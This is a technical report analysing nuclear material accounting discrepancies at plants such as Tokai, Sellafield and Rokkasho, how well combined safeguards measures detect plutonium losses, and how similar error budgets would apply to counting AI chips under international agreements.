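The tests described so far check whether measurement error could explain a difference. But in the best-documented cases of large differences, the main cause was often plutonium that had settled inside equipment or bypassed the tank where the operator was supposed to measure it.

### Plutonium left in the equipment

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, made reactor fuel from uranium and plutonium oxide powders. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Lyman recounts that soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed an unusually large amount of powder left in the boxes. PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed an instrument to measure this hold-up in place, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%, partly because of biases.

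By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities. Even if the instrument had found exactly 69 kg in the boxes, the true hold-up could have been lower. If the instrument's 15% uncertainty is one standard deviation, or about 10 kg, the hold-up could have been 17 kg lower at 95% confidence, so inspectors could not have excluded the loss of two significant quantities. If the 15% is two standard deviations, the margin is 8.5 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. Repeating the measurements would not have removed the biases.

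The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing glove boxes, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. The clean-out showed that the plutonium still in the boxes had not been stolen, which no statistical test could have shown. Kuperman and colleagues object that this only partly resolved the discrepancy, because the remaining MUF was not below one significant quantity.

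Hold-up that accumulates steadily looks the same in the accounts as a protracted theft. At this plant, hold-up grew by an average of about 1 kg a month over six years. A sequential test could correctly signal that material was leaving the measured inventory, but the balances could not show whether it was still in the building.

Estimates of hold-up can also be badly wrong. When a similar plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator, Areva, expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the glove boxes. In October 2009 the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that the clean-up had already yielded 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The French Nuclear Safety Authority ordered the work to stop. Kuperman and colleagues call this an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, but the gap between 8 and 39 kg is nearer four. A total of 39 kg would mean the estimate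 was too low by a factor of almost five, while the errors that make up σMUF are mostly a few per cent or less.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff dismantling an old fuel fabrication plant at Dounreay in Scotland found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it in ventilation ducts. The UK Atomic Energy Authority had always maintained that the site's discrepancies came from the accounting process and did not mean material had been lost. Anti-nuclear campaigners had cited the discrepancies as a sign that controls were too loose to prevent trafficking. The find supports the operator's position for those 2.29 kg, but it also supports a milder version of the campaigners' complaint, because for years the accounts had not shown where this uranium was.

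When material held up in a plant's equipment is recovered, the apparent loss eventually reverses. Sellafield in northwest England has closed its Magnox reprocessing plant, which treated fuel from Britain's early reactors, and is cleaning it out. *Sellafield* (2026), an inspection report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that the plant's accounts have changed from a loss of material to a gain. At the November 2025 inspection, ONR found that the operator no longer assessed inventory differences quantitatively. ONR called this a minor shortfall, rated the inspection green, and asked the operator either to produce a statistical analysis or to show that a qualitative one was sufficient.

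A qualitative analysis seems risky at this stage. If workers dislodge 20 kg of unrecorded plutonium and someone takes 8 kg before anyone measures it, the books will show a gain of 12 kg. Without a numerical estimate of how much should come out, nobody would have reason to question that figure.

### Scrap that was hard to measure

Decades of fuel research and production at Tokai also left a stock of scrap that contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to mid-1990s press reports cited by Lyman. Los Alamos had developed a neutron counter that worked well for clean scrap. But moisture and other impurities containing light elements produce extra neutrons, and the measurement uncertainty for heavily contaminated scrap was 10 to 50%.

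Lyman applies the lower figure to 150 kg and concludes that inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of more than six significant quantities. The calculation multiplies 15 kg, which is 10% of 150 kg, by 3.29 to get about 49 kg. This treats the 10% as an error shared by all the scrap. If the scrap were in 100 equal containers with independent errors of 10%, the error in the total would be only 1.5 kg and the detectable loss 4.9 kg. The actual detectable loss is probably in between, because moisture varies from container to container but always adds neutrons.

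The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could analyse it accurately. In 1998 it announced a five-year programme to reduce the stock and make it more uniform. Lyman, writing in 2005, could find no public information about the outcome.

### Plutonium that never reached the measuring tank

Tokai's reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy of 206 kg, about 3% of the 6,890 kg of plutonium it had extracted since 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government announced the shortfall in January of that year and denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. An official quoted in Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) attributed it mostly to measuring shortcomings and miscalculations.

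The 206 kg was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, so it was not part of the plant's MUF. The shipper's figure came from computer codes that reactor operators use to calculate how much plutonium their fuel has produced. Tokai measured the receiver's figure in the accountability tank, after chopping and dissolving the fuel.

A working group of the government, the IAEA and the operator examined the difference. Its results appeared in April in a report by Japan's science ministry, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003):

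| Part of the difference | Plutonium | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck to pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg | Neutron monitor developed with Los Alamos |
| Radioactive decay before measurement | 29 kg | Calculation for the years before 1994, when the accounts did not allow for decay |
| Sludge washed from filters into waste tanks | 106 kg | Analysis of the tanks and of waste already turned into glass |
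| Still unexplained | 59 kg | |

The sludge was fuel residue that had not dissolved. Filters caught it before the accountability tank, and the liquid used to wash them carried it straight to the tanks for highly radioactive waste. Better analysis showed 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks, and another 17 kg had already gone to the glass plant. The ministry rounds the sum to 110 kg. About 4 kg of this had passed through the accountability tank, and the other 106 kg had not.

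The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) attributed the discrepancy to a "computational error". That term fits the 29 kg of decay well enough, but another 118 kg was real plutonium in waste that the plant had underestimated or not measured.

MEXT judged the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors, and reported that the IAEA had confirmed this. It added that the IAEA saw no risk of diversion, based on inspections, seals and surveillance. Lyman asks how the ministry could derive such precise figures when plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is so hard to measure. The ministry partly answers this in its report by describing the methods, but it gives no error limits. At the 2022 target values for highly radioactive liquid waste, the systematic error in the 94 kg alone would be about 8 kg.

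The remaining 59 kg is also weak evidence for or against a loss. If the reactor calculations had a shared error of 1%, the cumulative difference would have a standard deviation of 69 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable. But a loss would then have to reach about 227 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected.

Plutonium also went missing before it reached an accountancy tank at Thorp, Sellafield's newer reprocessing plant. A feed pipe to one of the plant's two accountancy tanks leaked, and 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, collected inside the plant. Several safety indicators that might have revealed the leak were malfunctioning. As Lyman acknowledges, the first sign came from the accounts. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, the operator's Safeguards Department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver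 difference. Staff confirmed the leak a month later.

The loss was 24 significant quantities, or seven times the σMUF of the model plant, so even a yearly test of MUF would almost certainly have detected it if it had occurred after the accountancy tank. But plutonium that leaks out before the tank is never included in the measured input, so the balances for the rest of the process should have closed normally, however often the operator calculated them.

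In its review of the accident, the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), praised its Safeguards Department. It also explained that the accounts provided overall balances and could not track material in near real time, and it recommended a new tracking system. Lyman finds this baffling, because BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy at Thorp was "fully operational". He calls that claim a bluff. A more charitable reading is that the system worked for the part of the plant it covered. If so, BNFL was not bluffing, but a state could still divert material from the part the system did not cover.

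Euratom had access to BNFL's accounts and process data, but there is no indication that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner. Kuperman and colleagues compare the eight-month delay with the one-month goal for separated plutonium. The leaked solution still contained the fission products of spent fuel, so the three-month goal is arguably the right comparison, but the delay exceeded that too.

### Sellafield's yearly figures

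In February 2005, while the leak was still undiscovered, an audit at Sellafield found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Kuperman and colleagues attribute this amount to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant, but Lyman's earlier account attributes it to Sellafield as a whole, which fits the British practice of publishing one figure per site. BNFL said that no material had left its plants and that its methods were internationally recognized as best practice. In the Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium*, a spokeswoman called a loss of about 30 kg "only" a "book figure" at a site that processes hundreds of tonnes.

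Whether 29.6 kg is alarming depends on σMUF. If σMUF was 27 kg, as in the model plant, measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss at least this large in 14% of years. If it was 6.7 kg, as Thorp's designers expected, measurement error would almost never do so. The hundreds of tonnes the spokeswoman mentioned make a large σMUF more plausible, but they also mean that a larger theft could go unnoticed.

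In a statement about its MUF figures, quoted by the environmental news site edie, BNFL compared itself to the gold industry, where the amount recovered never exactly matches the estimate for the ore. The comparison fits Tokai's 206 kg better than it fits MUF, because a reactor operator's calculation resembles a geologist's estimate, whereas MUF comes from comparing the plant's own measurements.

More recent figures vary just as widely. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2022/23* gives an apparent loss of 25.2 kg of plutonium at Sellafield. The table below adds ONR's figures for 2014/15, 2016/17, 2018/19, 2019/20, 2020/21 and 2021/22. ONR reports losses as negative, so the signs here are reversed to match the usual definition of MUF.

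| Year | Plutonium MUF at Sellafield |
|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 1.7 kg |
| 2016/17 | 38.2 kg |
| 2018/19 | 38.5 kg |
| 2019/20 | 2.1 kg |
| 2020/21 | −16.8 kg |
| 2021/22 | 2.9 kg |
| 2022/23 | 25.2 kg |

The apparent losses over the five years to 2022/23 total 52 kg, an average of about 10 kg a year. The yearly values have a standard deviation of 22 kg. If they are independent, the average has a standard error of nearly 10 kg, so it is about one standard error above zero. The five values therefore do not establish a persistent loss, but the 95% upper limit on the average is about 31 kg a year, so they do not rule one out either.

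ONR's *Nuclear materials balance* explains that a negative figure does not imply a real loss, and that the differences are one of several indicators, alongside measures such as radiation monitors at plant exits. Its table for 2016/17 goes further, stating that the figures "show no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft". With a σMUF of 27 kg, the upper limit on the loss that year would be 83 kg, so the figures would rule out only losses larger than that. ONR could make the tables far more informative by giving σMUF with each figure.

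Hansard (1994), the record of the UK Parliament, lists Sellafield's plutonium figures from 1982–83 onward. Five of the first seven, all from the 1980s, were apparent gains rather than losses, and the average of the seven was a gain of 3 kg a year. This may be chance, but a constant measurement bias would also produce it. With such a bias, someone could take 3 kg a year and the books would balance on average.

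The cumulative figures for the US weapons programme are much larger. In 1996 the US Department of Energy declared that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994, and that 2.8 tonnes of this was inventory difference. That is 2.5% of the total, or 350 significant quantities. The department's explanations included hold-up and poorly measured waste, as at the Japanese plants. Nobody can confirm or refute them from the cumulative difference alone, because it combines fifty years of differences from many plants and doesn't show when or where each arose.

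### When inspectors and operators disagree

In 2002, before the glove boxes at Cadarache were dismantled, Euratom reported that its yearly check of the plant had found an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for. Neither Lyman nor Kuperman and colleagues give a figure for the amount. Euratom mentioned high values of MUF again in its 2003 report. By September 2004 it had accepted the explanation that the inspectors' and the operator's measurements differed and that old records described some of the material poorly.

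Lyman objects that poor historical records should have caused trouble well before 2002. The plutonium found in 2009 suggests that unrecorded hold-up may also have contributed. If so, Euratom accepted an explanation that was at best incomplete.

The discrepancy at Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories was smaller and had less to do with the size of a possible theft. In 2011 IAEA inspectors checked natural uranium metal and process waste from conversion experiments Iran had carried out between 1995 and 2002. Their measurements differed from the operator's declaration by 19.8 kg. That much natural uranium contains about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, or 0.2% of the 75 kg significant quantity, so a test designed to detect the loss of a significant quantity would not flag it.

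The discrepancy in the old waste mattered because it concerned the history of Iran's programme. It could mean that someone had measured the waste badly, or that Iran had used more or less uranium in the experiments than it declared. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA reduced the discrepancy in August 2012 after further analysis and clarifications from Iran. Part of it was still unresolved as of early 2013.

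### Why the explanations took so long

| Discrepancy | Began or first noticed | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove boxes at Tokai | Soon after 1988 | Most of the plutonium recovered by 1996 | About 8 years |
| Spent fuel at Tokai | From 1977 | All but 59 kg explained in 2003 | Up to 26 years |
| Cadarache | 2002 | Explanation accepted in 2004 | About 2 years |
| Thorp leak | Mid-2004 | Leak confirmed in April 2005 | About 9 months |
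| Jabr Ibn Hayan | 2011 | Partly explained in 2012, still open in early 2013 | More than 1 year |

Better tests would have shortened few of these delays. At the Tokai fuel plant, everyone knew about the discrepancy and roughly where the plutonium was. The delay came because the operator did not want to stop production and open its equipment. At the reprocessing plant, the working group needed a new monitor for the cladding and better chemical analysis of the waste. Thorp is the only plant where comparing existing figures more often might have made a large difference.

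Lyman blames the IAEA for part of the delay, because it is reluctant to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a violation of a safeguards agreement and so has little leverage over an operator that refuses to cooperate. The Japanese ministry conceded that the correction at Tokai had taken too long and promised to respond faster in future. But a rule that counted every unexplained 8 kg as a violation would have put Japan in breach for years over powder that was still in the plant's glove boxes.

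At the fuel plant, the IAEA demanded that the operator remove the held-up material, measure it properly and then see how much was still missing. This was a better remedy than raising σMUF to cover the hold-up. It gives an answer within weeks only if the equipment is easy to open and clean, and the operator has to arrange that before the plant starts up.

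## Measures used where accounting alone falls short

An inspectorate can also install its own equipment before a plant starts up. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities did this at Rokkasho, the large reprocessing plant in northern Japan for which Miller's formula gave a detectable loss of 246 kg. They installed cameras, radiation detectors, tank gauges and a laboratory. LASCAR, a forum of governments and inspectorates that met from 1988 to 1992, had concluded that inspectors could safeguard plants of this size effectively with existing techniques.

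Many of the methods came from trials at the older Tokai plant. A review of the lessons of Rokkasho by PNNL (2010), a US national laboratory, lists more accurate pressure gauges for measuring tank volumes, near-real-time accountancy, solution monitoring, and seals and cameras. It also cites a 1987 IAEA improvement plan for Tokai, which found that the agency did not understand the plant's operations well enough. More instruments do not solve that problem, because inspectors must know what normal operation looks like to recognise a departure from it.

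### Seals and cameras

Safeguards specialists use the term "containment and surveillance" for seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or a door since the inspector's last visit. If the seal is intact, the inspector can keep using the earlier measurement of the contents. This saves work and keeps new measurement errors out of the material balance, but it does not make the earlier measurement more accurate.

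Part of a camera's detection probability is easy to calculate. If a removal takes ten minutes in full view and the camera takes a picture every fifteen minutes, the chance that at least one picture shows the removal is two in three. If the camera takes a picture every five minutes, at least one is certain to show it. It is harder to calculate how likely the reviewer is to recognise the removal, or how likely the state is to use a route that the camera covers.

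A camera image does not show how much material is present. A flask that should hold 3 kg of plutonium looks the same with 4 kg in it, and solution flowing through a pipe behind a concrete wall does not appear at all. This limitation matters most when a camera fails. In a store of sealed cans, the inspector can remeasure a sample of the cans. In the process area, the camera was installed because the material balance was uncertain, yet the inspector has to fall back on that balance.

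The effect of random inspections is easier to quantify. At Tokai, the IAEA could demand access to a randomly chosen part of the site at two hours' notice. If inspectors make twelve such visits a year to a given area, and a diversion leaves visible traces there for one week, the chance that at least one visit falls in that week is about 21%.

### Unattended radiation monitors

At peak, Rokkasho was to receive up to 1,000 spent fuel assemblies in 90 days, too many for inspectors to watch each one arrive. Radiation detectors linked to cameras record the movements instead. A pair of detectors along a route can also show the direction of travel, because one responds before the other.

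Some monitors measure the amount of plutonium as well. The 2022 target for a neutron counter measuring a can of plutonium oxide is a total error of 1.1%, so a half-empty can would be obvious. Small removals from every can are harder to detect. If the model plant ships its 8,000 kg in 2,000 cans of 4 kg, a state could take 8 kg by removing 4 g from each, which is less than a tenth of the counter's error. Adding up the measurements of all the cans does not help much either, because the counter's 0.5% systematic error comes to 40 kg over the year.

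An inspectorate can test an exit monitor by carrying known sources past it. This gives a measured detection probability, but only for that exit and the amount of shielding used.

Chew, Emmer and colleagues, from the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards office and the operator, describe extensive joint-use systems for unattended assay and surveillance at J-MOX, a fuel fabrication plant under construction on the Rokkasho site. Sharing equipment avoids installing everything twice in a crowded plant, but a fault in a shared detector, or a false signal fed into it, could mislead everyone who uses it.

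### Solution levels in tanks

Most of the plutonium inside a reprocessing plant is in solution. Gas flows slowly through tubes that reach different depths in a tank, and the pressure needed to push the gas out of a tube depends on the weight of liquid above the tube's end. The pressure difference between two tubes whose ends are a known vertical distance apart gives the liquid's density. The pressure at the deeper tube then gives the liquid level, which a calibration converts to a volume. Software compares what leaves one tank with what arrives in the next.

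How well tank monitoring can detect a loss depends on the plutonium concentration. At 2.5 g per litre, typical of freshly dissolved fuel, 8 kg of plutonium is contained in 3,200 litres, which nobody could draw off unnoticed from a monitored tank. In purified product at 250 g per litre, the same amount is contained in only 32 litres.

Suppose the model plant moves its product between two tanks in 200 transfers of 160 litres a year. If both tanks meet the 2022 target for volume, the difference between their measurements of a transfer has a standard deviation of about 0.27 litres, or 70 g of plutonium. A sudden loss of 32 litres, which contains 8 kg of plutonium, would be obvious. A state could take the same amount over a year by removing 40 g from every transfer, and each removal would be well within the measurement error. The two tanks' systematic errors add up to 11 kg over the year, so a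 test on the total would detect this loss only 17% of the time. Like frequent balances, solution monitoring therefore detects abrupt losses well but protracted ones poorly.

Burr and Hamada describe accounting as the only safeguards system whose benefits are routinely quantified, and say that doing the same for process monitoring is a challenge. They quantify the benefits of process monitoring only as a source of data for more frequent balances. Simulations can also give the probability of detecting a specified theft from a specified tank, but that probability applies only to the simulated scenario, and a state can choose a different one.

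### The on-site laboratory

Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory where the inspectorates do their own analyses. Without it, they would have to ship radioactive samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and wait for the results, which would make it hard to meet the one-month detection goal.

Because the laboratory produces measurements, its contribution to detection can be calculated from the variance of MUF − D. At the model plant, replacing the hybrid K-edge method with isotope dilution for the input would lower the standard deviation from 45 kg to 27 kg and raise the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg from 7% to 9%. The yearly test alone is therefore a weak reason to have a laboratory. The laboratory is probably more valuable for finding false records early.

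*Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014), a conference paper, explains that the operator's laboratory analyses thousands of samples from many process streams, and that inspectors need to see its procedures and quality control as well as its results. Such a review can expose a bias that paired measurements miss.

### The state as a whole

A government that diverts plutonium also needs somewhere to turn it into metal and people to design a weapon. Inspectors look for signs of this work in satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and dust samples. The IAEA notes in the foreword to its glossary that safeguards now put greater emphasis on the "State as a whole", with an approach tailored to each country.

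This evidence affects the estimated probability that a diversion is under way before anyone looks at the balance. If the analyst starts from a probability of 1%, and a state evaluation would have a 50% chance of finding some sign of a weapons programme if there were one, then finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.5%. This is a larger reduction than a yearly balance with a σMUF of 27 kg can achieve. But the 50% figure is a guess, and there are too few known cases of diversion to check it. The evaluation also would not reveal an employee stealing plutonium independently, or a government that takes the material before building the workshop.

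### Rokkasho's accounts and its schedule

Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) argued that the safeguards planned for Rokkasho would be unable to detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium on an annual basis. The LASCAR forum had concluded nearly the opposite. Whether accounting can detect such losses depends on how much the plant processes, and Rokkasho would process less at first.

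According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, plans to extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027. It expects to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, with the plant running at half its design capacity. A planning document published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission gives 1.4 tonnes for fiscal 2028. The table applies the model plant's error budget to these amounts, with 40 kg batches, one calibration a year and a 5% false alarm probability.

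| Stage | Plutonium | σMUF | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | 0.6 t | 2.1 kg | 98% | 7 kg |
| Fiscal 2028 | 1.4 t | 4.8 kg | 51% | 16 kg |
| Fiscal 2030 | 3.2 t | 10.7 kg | 18% | 35 kg |
| Full capacity | 6.4 t | 21 kg | 10% | 70 kg |

These estimates are based on target values rather than measurements from the plant, and they leave out the plutonium in the vessels. That omission matters most in the first year. If 200 kg were still in the process at the closing inventory, measured to 1%, the chance of detection in fiscal 2027 would fall from 98% to about 87%. The first campaign would still be the best opportunity to find out how well the plant's accounts close, because a shortfall of one significant quantity would probably be detected. Greenpeace is right about the balance at full capacity, but whether it is right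 about the whole system depends on the other measures.

Completion of the Rokkasho plant may well be delayed again. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements and gave the current deadline as the end of March 2027, which the governor of Aomori said the company would certainly miss. In June Kansai Electric, a utility that wants to send fuel there, still reported the target as unchanged. By July, the Saitama Shimbun reported, an official of Japan's energy agency was telling the governor that completion might be delayed. On 7 September the Nuclear Regulation Authority was still asking the company for explanations it needed before an amended design application. At the end of 2026 the plant is unfinished, and no commercial campaign has tested its safeguards.

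Japan Nuclear Fuel had intended to run solutions and liquid waste through the plant only after completion, but in July 2026 it planned to begin earlier. Test runs with spent fuel had already separated plutonium at the site, so inspectors must start closing material balances before the plant opens.

### Several weak measures together

The case for combining these measures is that a diverter has to evade all of them. Suppose the yearly balance has a 9% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, as in the model plant, and cameras, radiation monitors and solution monitoring each have a 50% chance, a figure invented for this example. If the four measures are independent, the chance that all of them miss the loss is 0.91 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 11%, so the combined detection probability is 89%. A fifth independent measure with a 50% chance would raise it to 94%.

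False alarms combine in the same way. Four measures with a 5% false alarm probability each would raise at least one false alarm in 19% of years. Keeping the total at 5% would mean lowering each measure's false alarm probability to 1.3%, and the balance would then detect the loss 3% of the time instead of 9%.

Independence is the larger assumption. The three monitoring systems may share a power supply, a data network or a maintenance shutdown, and the same plant staff may have access to all of them, so they can fail together, as several safety indicators did at Thorp. In the next table, each system still has a 50% overall chance of detection, but a shared cause sometimes disables all three. Otherwise they work independently of each other. The material balance is treated as independent of the three systems in every case.

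| Chance that a shared cause disables all three | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 54% |

In the last row the three systems always succeed or fail together, so they detect no more than one would alone. With a 10% chance of shared failure, the combined probability cannot exceed 91%, however many cameras and detectors with the same weakness the inspectorate installs. To reach the 95% goal, the inspectorate would have to reduce that chance to below 5.5%, and someone would have to demonstrate the reduction.

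The state's choice of route can reduce the chance of detection more than any power cut. Suppose each of the three systems has a 90% chance of detecting a removal through the product store but only a 10% chance along a little-used maintenance route. Together they are almost certain to detect a removal through the store, but the combined probability along the maintenance route is only 34%, even if the systems are fully independent and the material balance adds its own 9% chance of detection. A planner who combined each system's 50% average over the two routes would have reported 89%.

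The argument for layers is sound as far as it goes, but it cannot produce a detection probability such as 95%. The measures may still deter a government planning a diversion, which does not know the probabilities either and may fear a camera it does not understand more than a balance whose error it can calculate. Accounting also relies on assumptions, including an accurate σMUF, but they are written down and others can vary them. An inspectorate could come closer to this for the other measures by listing the possible diversion routes, testing each system on each route with trial removals, and reporting the result for the worst route.

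### Molten salt in place of solution

Two newer kinds of plant would depend on these measures even more. In a molten-salt reactor with liquid fuel, the uranium or plutonium is dissolved in the salt that circulates through the core. There are no fuel assemblies to count, so the operator has to close a material balance as at a bulk plant, while fission and breeding constantly change the amount of material.

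Fission of about 1 g of heavy atoms releases one megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts of heat for 330 days consumes about 350 kg. Suppose all of it is plutonium, the salt holds 1,000 kg of plutonium at each inventory, and the operator can measure that amount with an independent error of 1% each time. The two inventories contribute 14 kg to σMUF. A 2% error in the calculated consumption contributes 7 kg, and the combined σMUF is 16 kg. The chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg is then 13%, and the loss detectable with 95% probability is 52 kg. Even with perfect knowledge of the consumption, the operator would have to measure the plutonium in the salt to 0.17% to meet the goal, and the salt is hot, corrosive and intensely radioactive.

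Material can also leave the salt without leaving the building. The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge shut down in 1969, and in 1994 engineers found that a few kilograms of uranium had migrated as gas from the stored salt into a charcoal filter. Material accounting would have shown an apparent loss, but a camera at the exit would not have recorded the movement.

Pyroprocessing recovers material from spent fuel with molten salt and electric current instead of acid and solvents. Workers remotely lower baskets of chopped fuel into the salt. Uranium collects on an electrode, while plutonium builds up in the salt until the operator extracts it together with other heavy elements. Because the fuel never becomes a uniform solution before separation begins, the process lacks the input accountability tank where a conventional plant makes its most important measurement.

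An earlier PNNL study of new reprocessing plants listed an accurate way to measure the plutonium in spent fuel, including metallic fast-reactor fuel, as a need. The method would need to verify total plutonium to about 5%, in line with the IAEA's criteria for detecting that part of a fuel assembly is missing. That may be accurate enough to check an assembly, but not to close a material balance. For a plant that takes in 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 5% standard deviation shared by all the fuel is 50 kg. If the product measurements have a systematic error of 1%, σMUF is 51 kg and the detectable loss is 168 kg. Improving the input measurement to 1% would reduce these to 14 kg and 47 kg, leaving out the plutonium in the salt.

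One proposed way to estimate plutonium in spent fuel is to count neutrons from curium, which is much easier to detect, and multiply by the ratio of plutonium to curium in a sample. The method works as long as the two elements stay together. If a process step separates them slightly, or someone separates them on purpose, the neutron count is no longer a reliable measure of the plutonium.

Containment is easier at a pyroprocessing plant than at a conventional one. Pyroprocessing is done in a heavily shielded cell with few openings, and its plutonium product is more radioactive than the purified oxide from Rokkasho, so monitors at the openings have a stronger signal to detect. Inspectors would still need to know how much material should pass through each opening, and they would get that figure from the operator's measurements of the salt.

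## An error budget for counting AI chips

The chips that train and run advanced AI systems are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them should be easier than measuring plutonium in molten salt. Governments have reason to count them because the United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and some proposed international agreements on AI would put every large group of chips under inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nuclear inspections as a precedent for verifying a whole country's chips.

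A country with a complete register of its chips would resemble an item facility, where the balance should be exactly zero. The balance has the same form as for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + production and imports − exports − retirements) − closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 registered chips, makes or imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 90,000. It should end the year with 1,160,000. If inspectors find 1,150,000, then 10,000 are unaccounted for. This example and the error budgets based on it are this report's own calculations.

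Inspectors who have a serial number for every entry can compare two lists and identify the 10,000 missing chips. An analyst outside the country doesn't have those lists and must estimate each term, so the balance has a standard deviation σ, as it does in a bulk plant.

### How many missing chips would matter

Chips have no agreed significant quantity. The verification proposals of 2025 and 2026 describe how large a hidden group of chips would have to be to matter, but that is not a limit on the error in a count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require inspection of any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands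 of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can be confident no secret project exists if they can account for "nearly all" chips and verify what those chips are doing.

A loss of 10,000 H100s would matter under any of these. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about this size or larger, provided nobody is hiding them. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s would take little more than a day to exceed the limit that their draft agreement sets on the computation used to train one AI model.

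To detect a loss of 10,000 chips with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the 3.29σ rule requires a σ of no more than 3,040, or 0.3% of the million chips. For a loss of 16 chips, σ could be no more than 5. No estimate could be that accurate, so a 16-chip limit requires a list of individual chips.

### Failed and retired chips

Error in the number of retirements can use up the whole allowance by itself. If the country retires 9% of its chips in a year and the analyst knows that number only to 5%, the error is 4,500 chips. Even if every other term were exact, the chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 would be 72%, and the loss detectable with 95% probability would be 14,800. To detect a loss of 10,000 with 95% probability, the analyst would have to know the number of retirements to 3.4%.

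Almost all of this error is systematic. If each chip independently had a 9% chance of retirement, the number retired would vary by only 286 due to chance. But an analyst who assumes a 9% rate when the true rate is 9.45% is off by 4,500 chips.

Published data do not support even the 5% figure. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. It also estimates that 2025 accounted for about half of all AI computing power sold to date, which suggests that sales were doubling every year. At that rate of growth, 14% of the stock would wear out in the following year if chips last exactly three years, 7% if they last four and 1.6% if they last six. For a stock of a million chips, that is between 16,000 and 143,000.

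Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not account for chip retirements, on the grounds that they probably have little effect on the cumulative stock. That is reasonable for a world total that may be wrong by tens of per cent, but not for a material balance that has to reveal a 1% loss.

Studies of hardware failure do not fill the gap, because they count errors, and many errors end in a restart or a repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. This extra capacity matters more for the closing stock than for retirements. An operator who needs a million working chips might keep 50,000 to 200,000 spares, and an inspector who counts only running machines would miss them. The operator could also claim that a stolen chip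 is away for repair.

With disposal records, inspectors could count retired chips instead of estimating their number. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere. A state could still report working chips as scrap, just as it might overstate the plutonium in its waste. But if 10,000 of the 90,000 reported disposals were false, an inspector who asked to see the remains of 27 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

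### Factory output and sales

A factory makes many chips on each silicon wafer, and only some of them pass testing. Suppose an inspector counts wafers with room for 375,000 chips and assumes a yield of 80%, or 300,000 working chips. If the yield is really 81%, the inspector's count misses 3,750 working chips. The error is systematic because the inspector applies the same assumed yield to every wafer. Reading each chip's serial number at the final test removes this error, though someone also has to check that the chips recorded as rejects really failed. Scher and Thiergart consider new chips comparatively easy to track, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

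Outside analysts don't see the wafers or the tests. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by dividing Nvidia's revenue from AI computing by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive has disclosed sales outside China up to October 2025, which can be compared with the estimate.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
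| Nvidia Hopper (the H100 generation) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell (its successor) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
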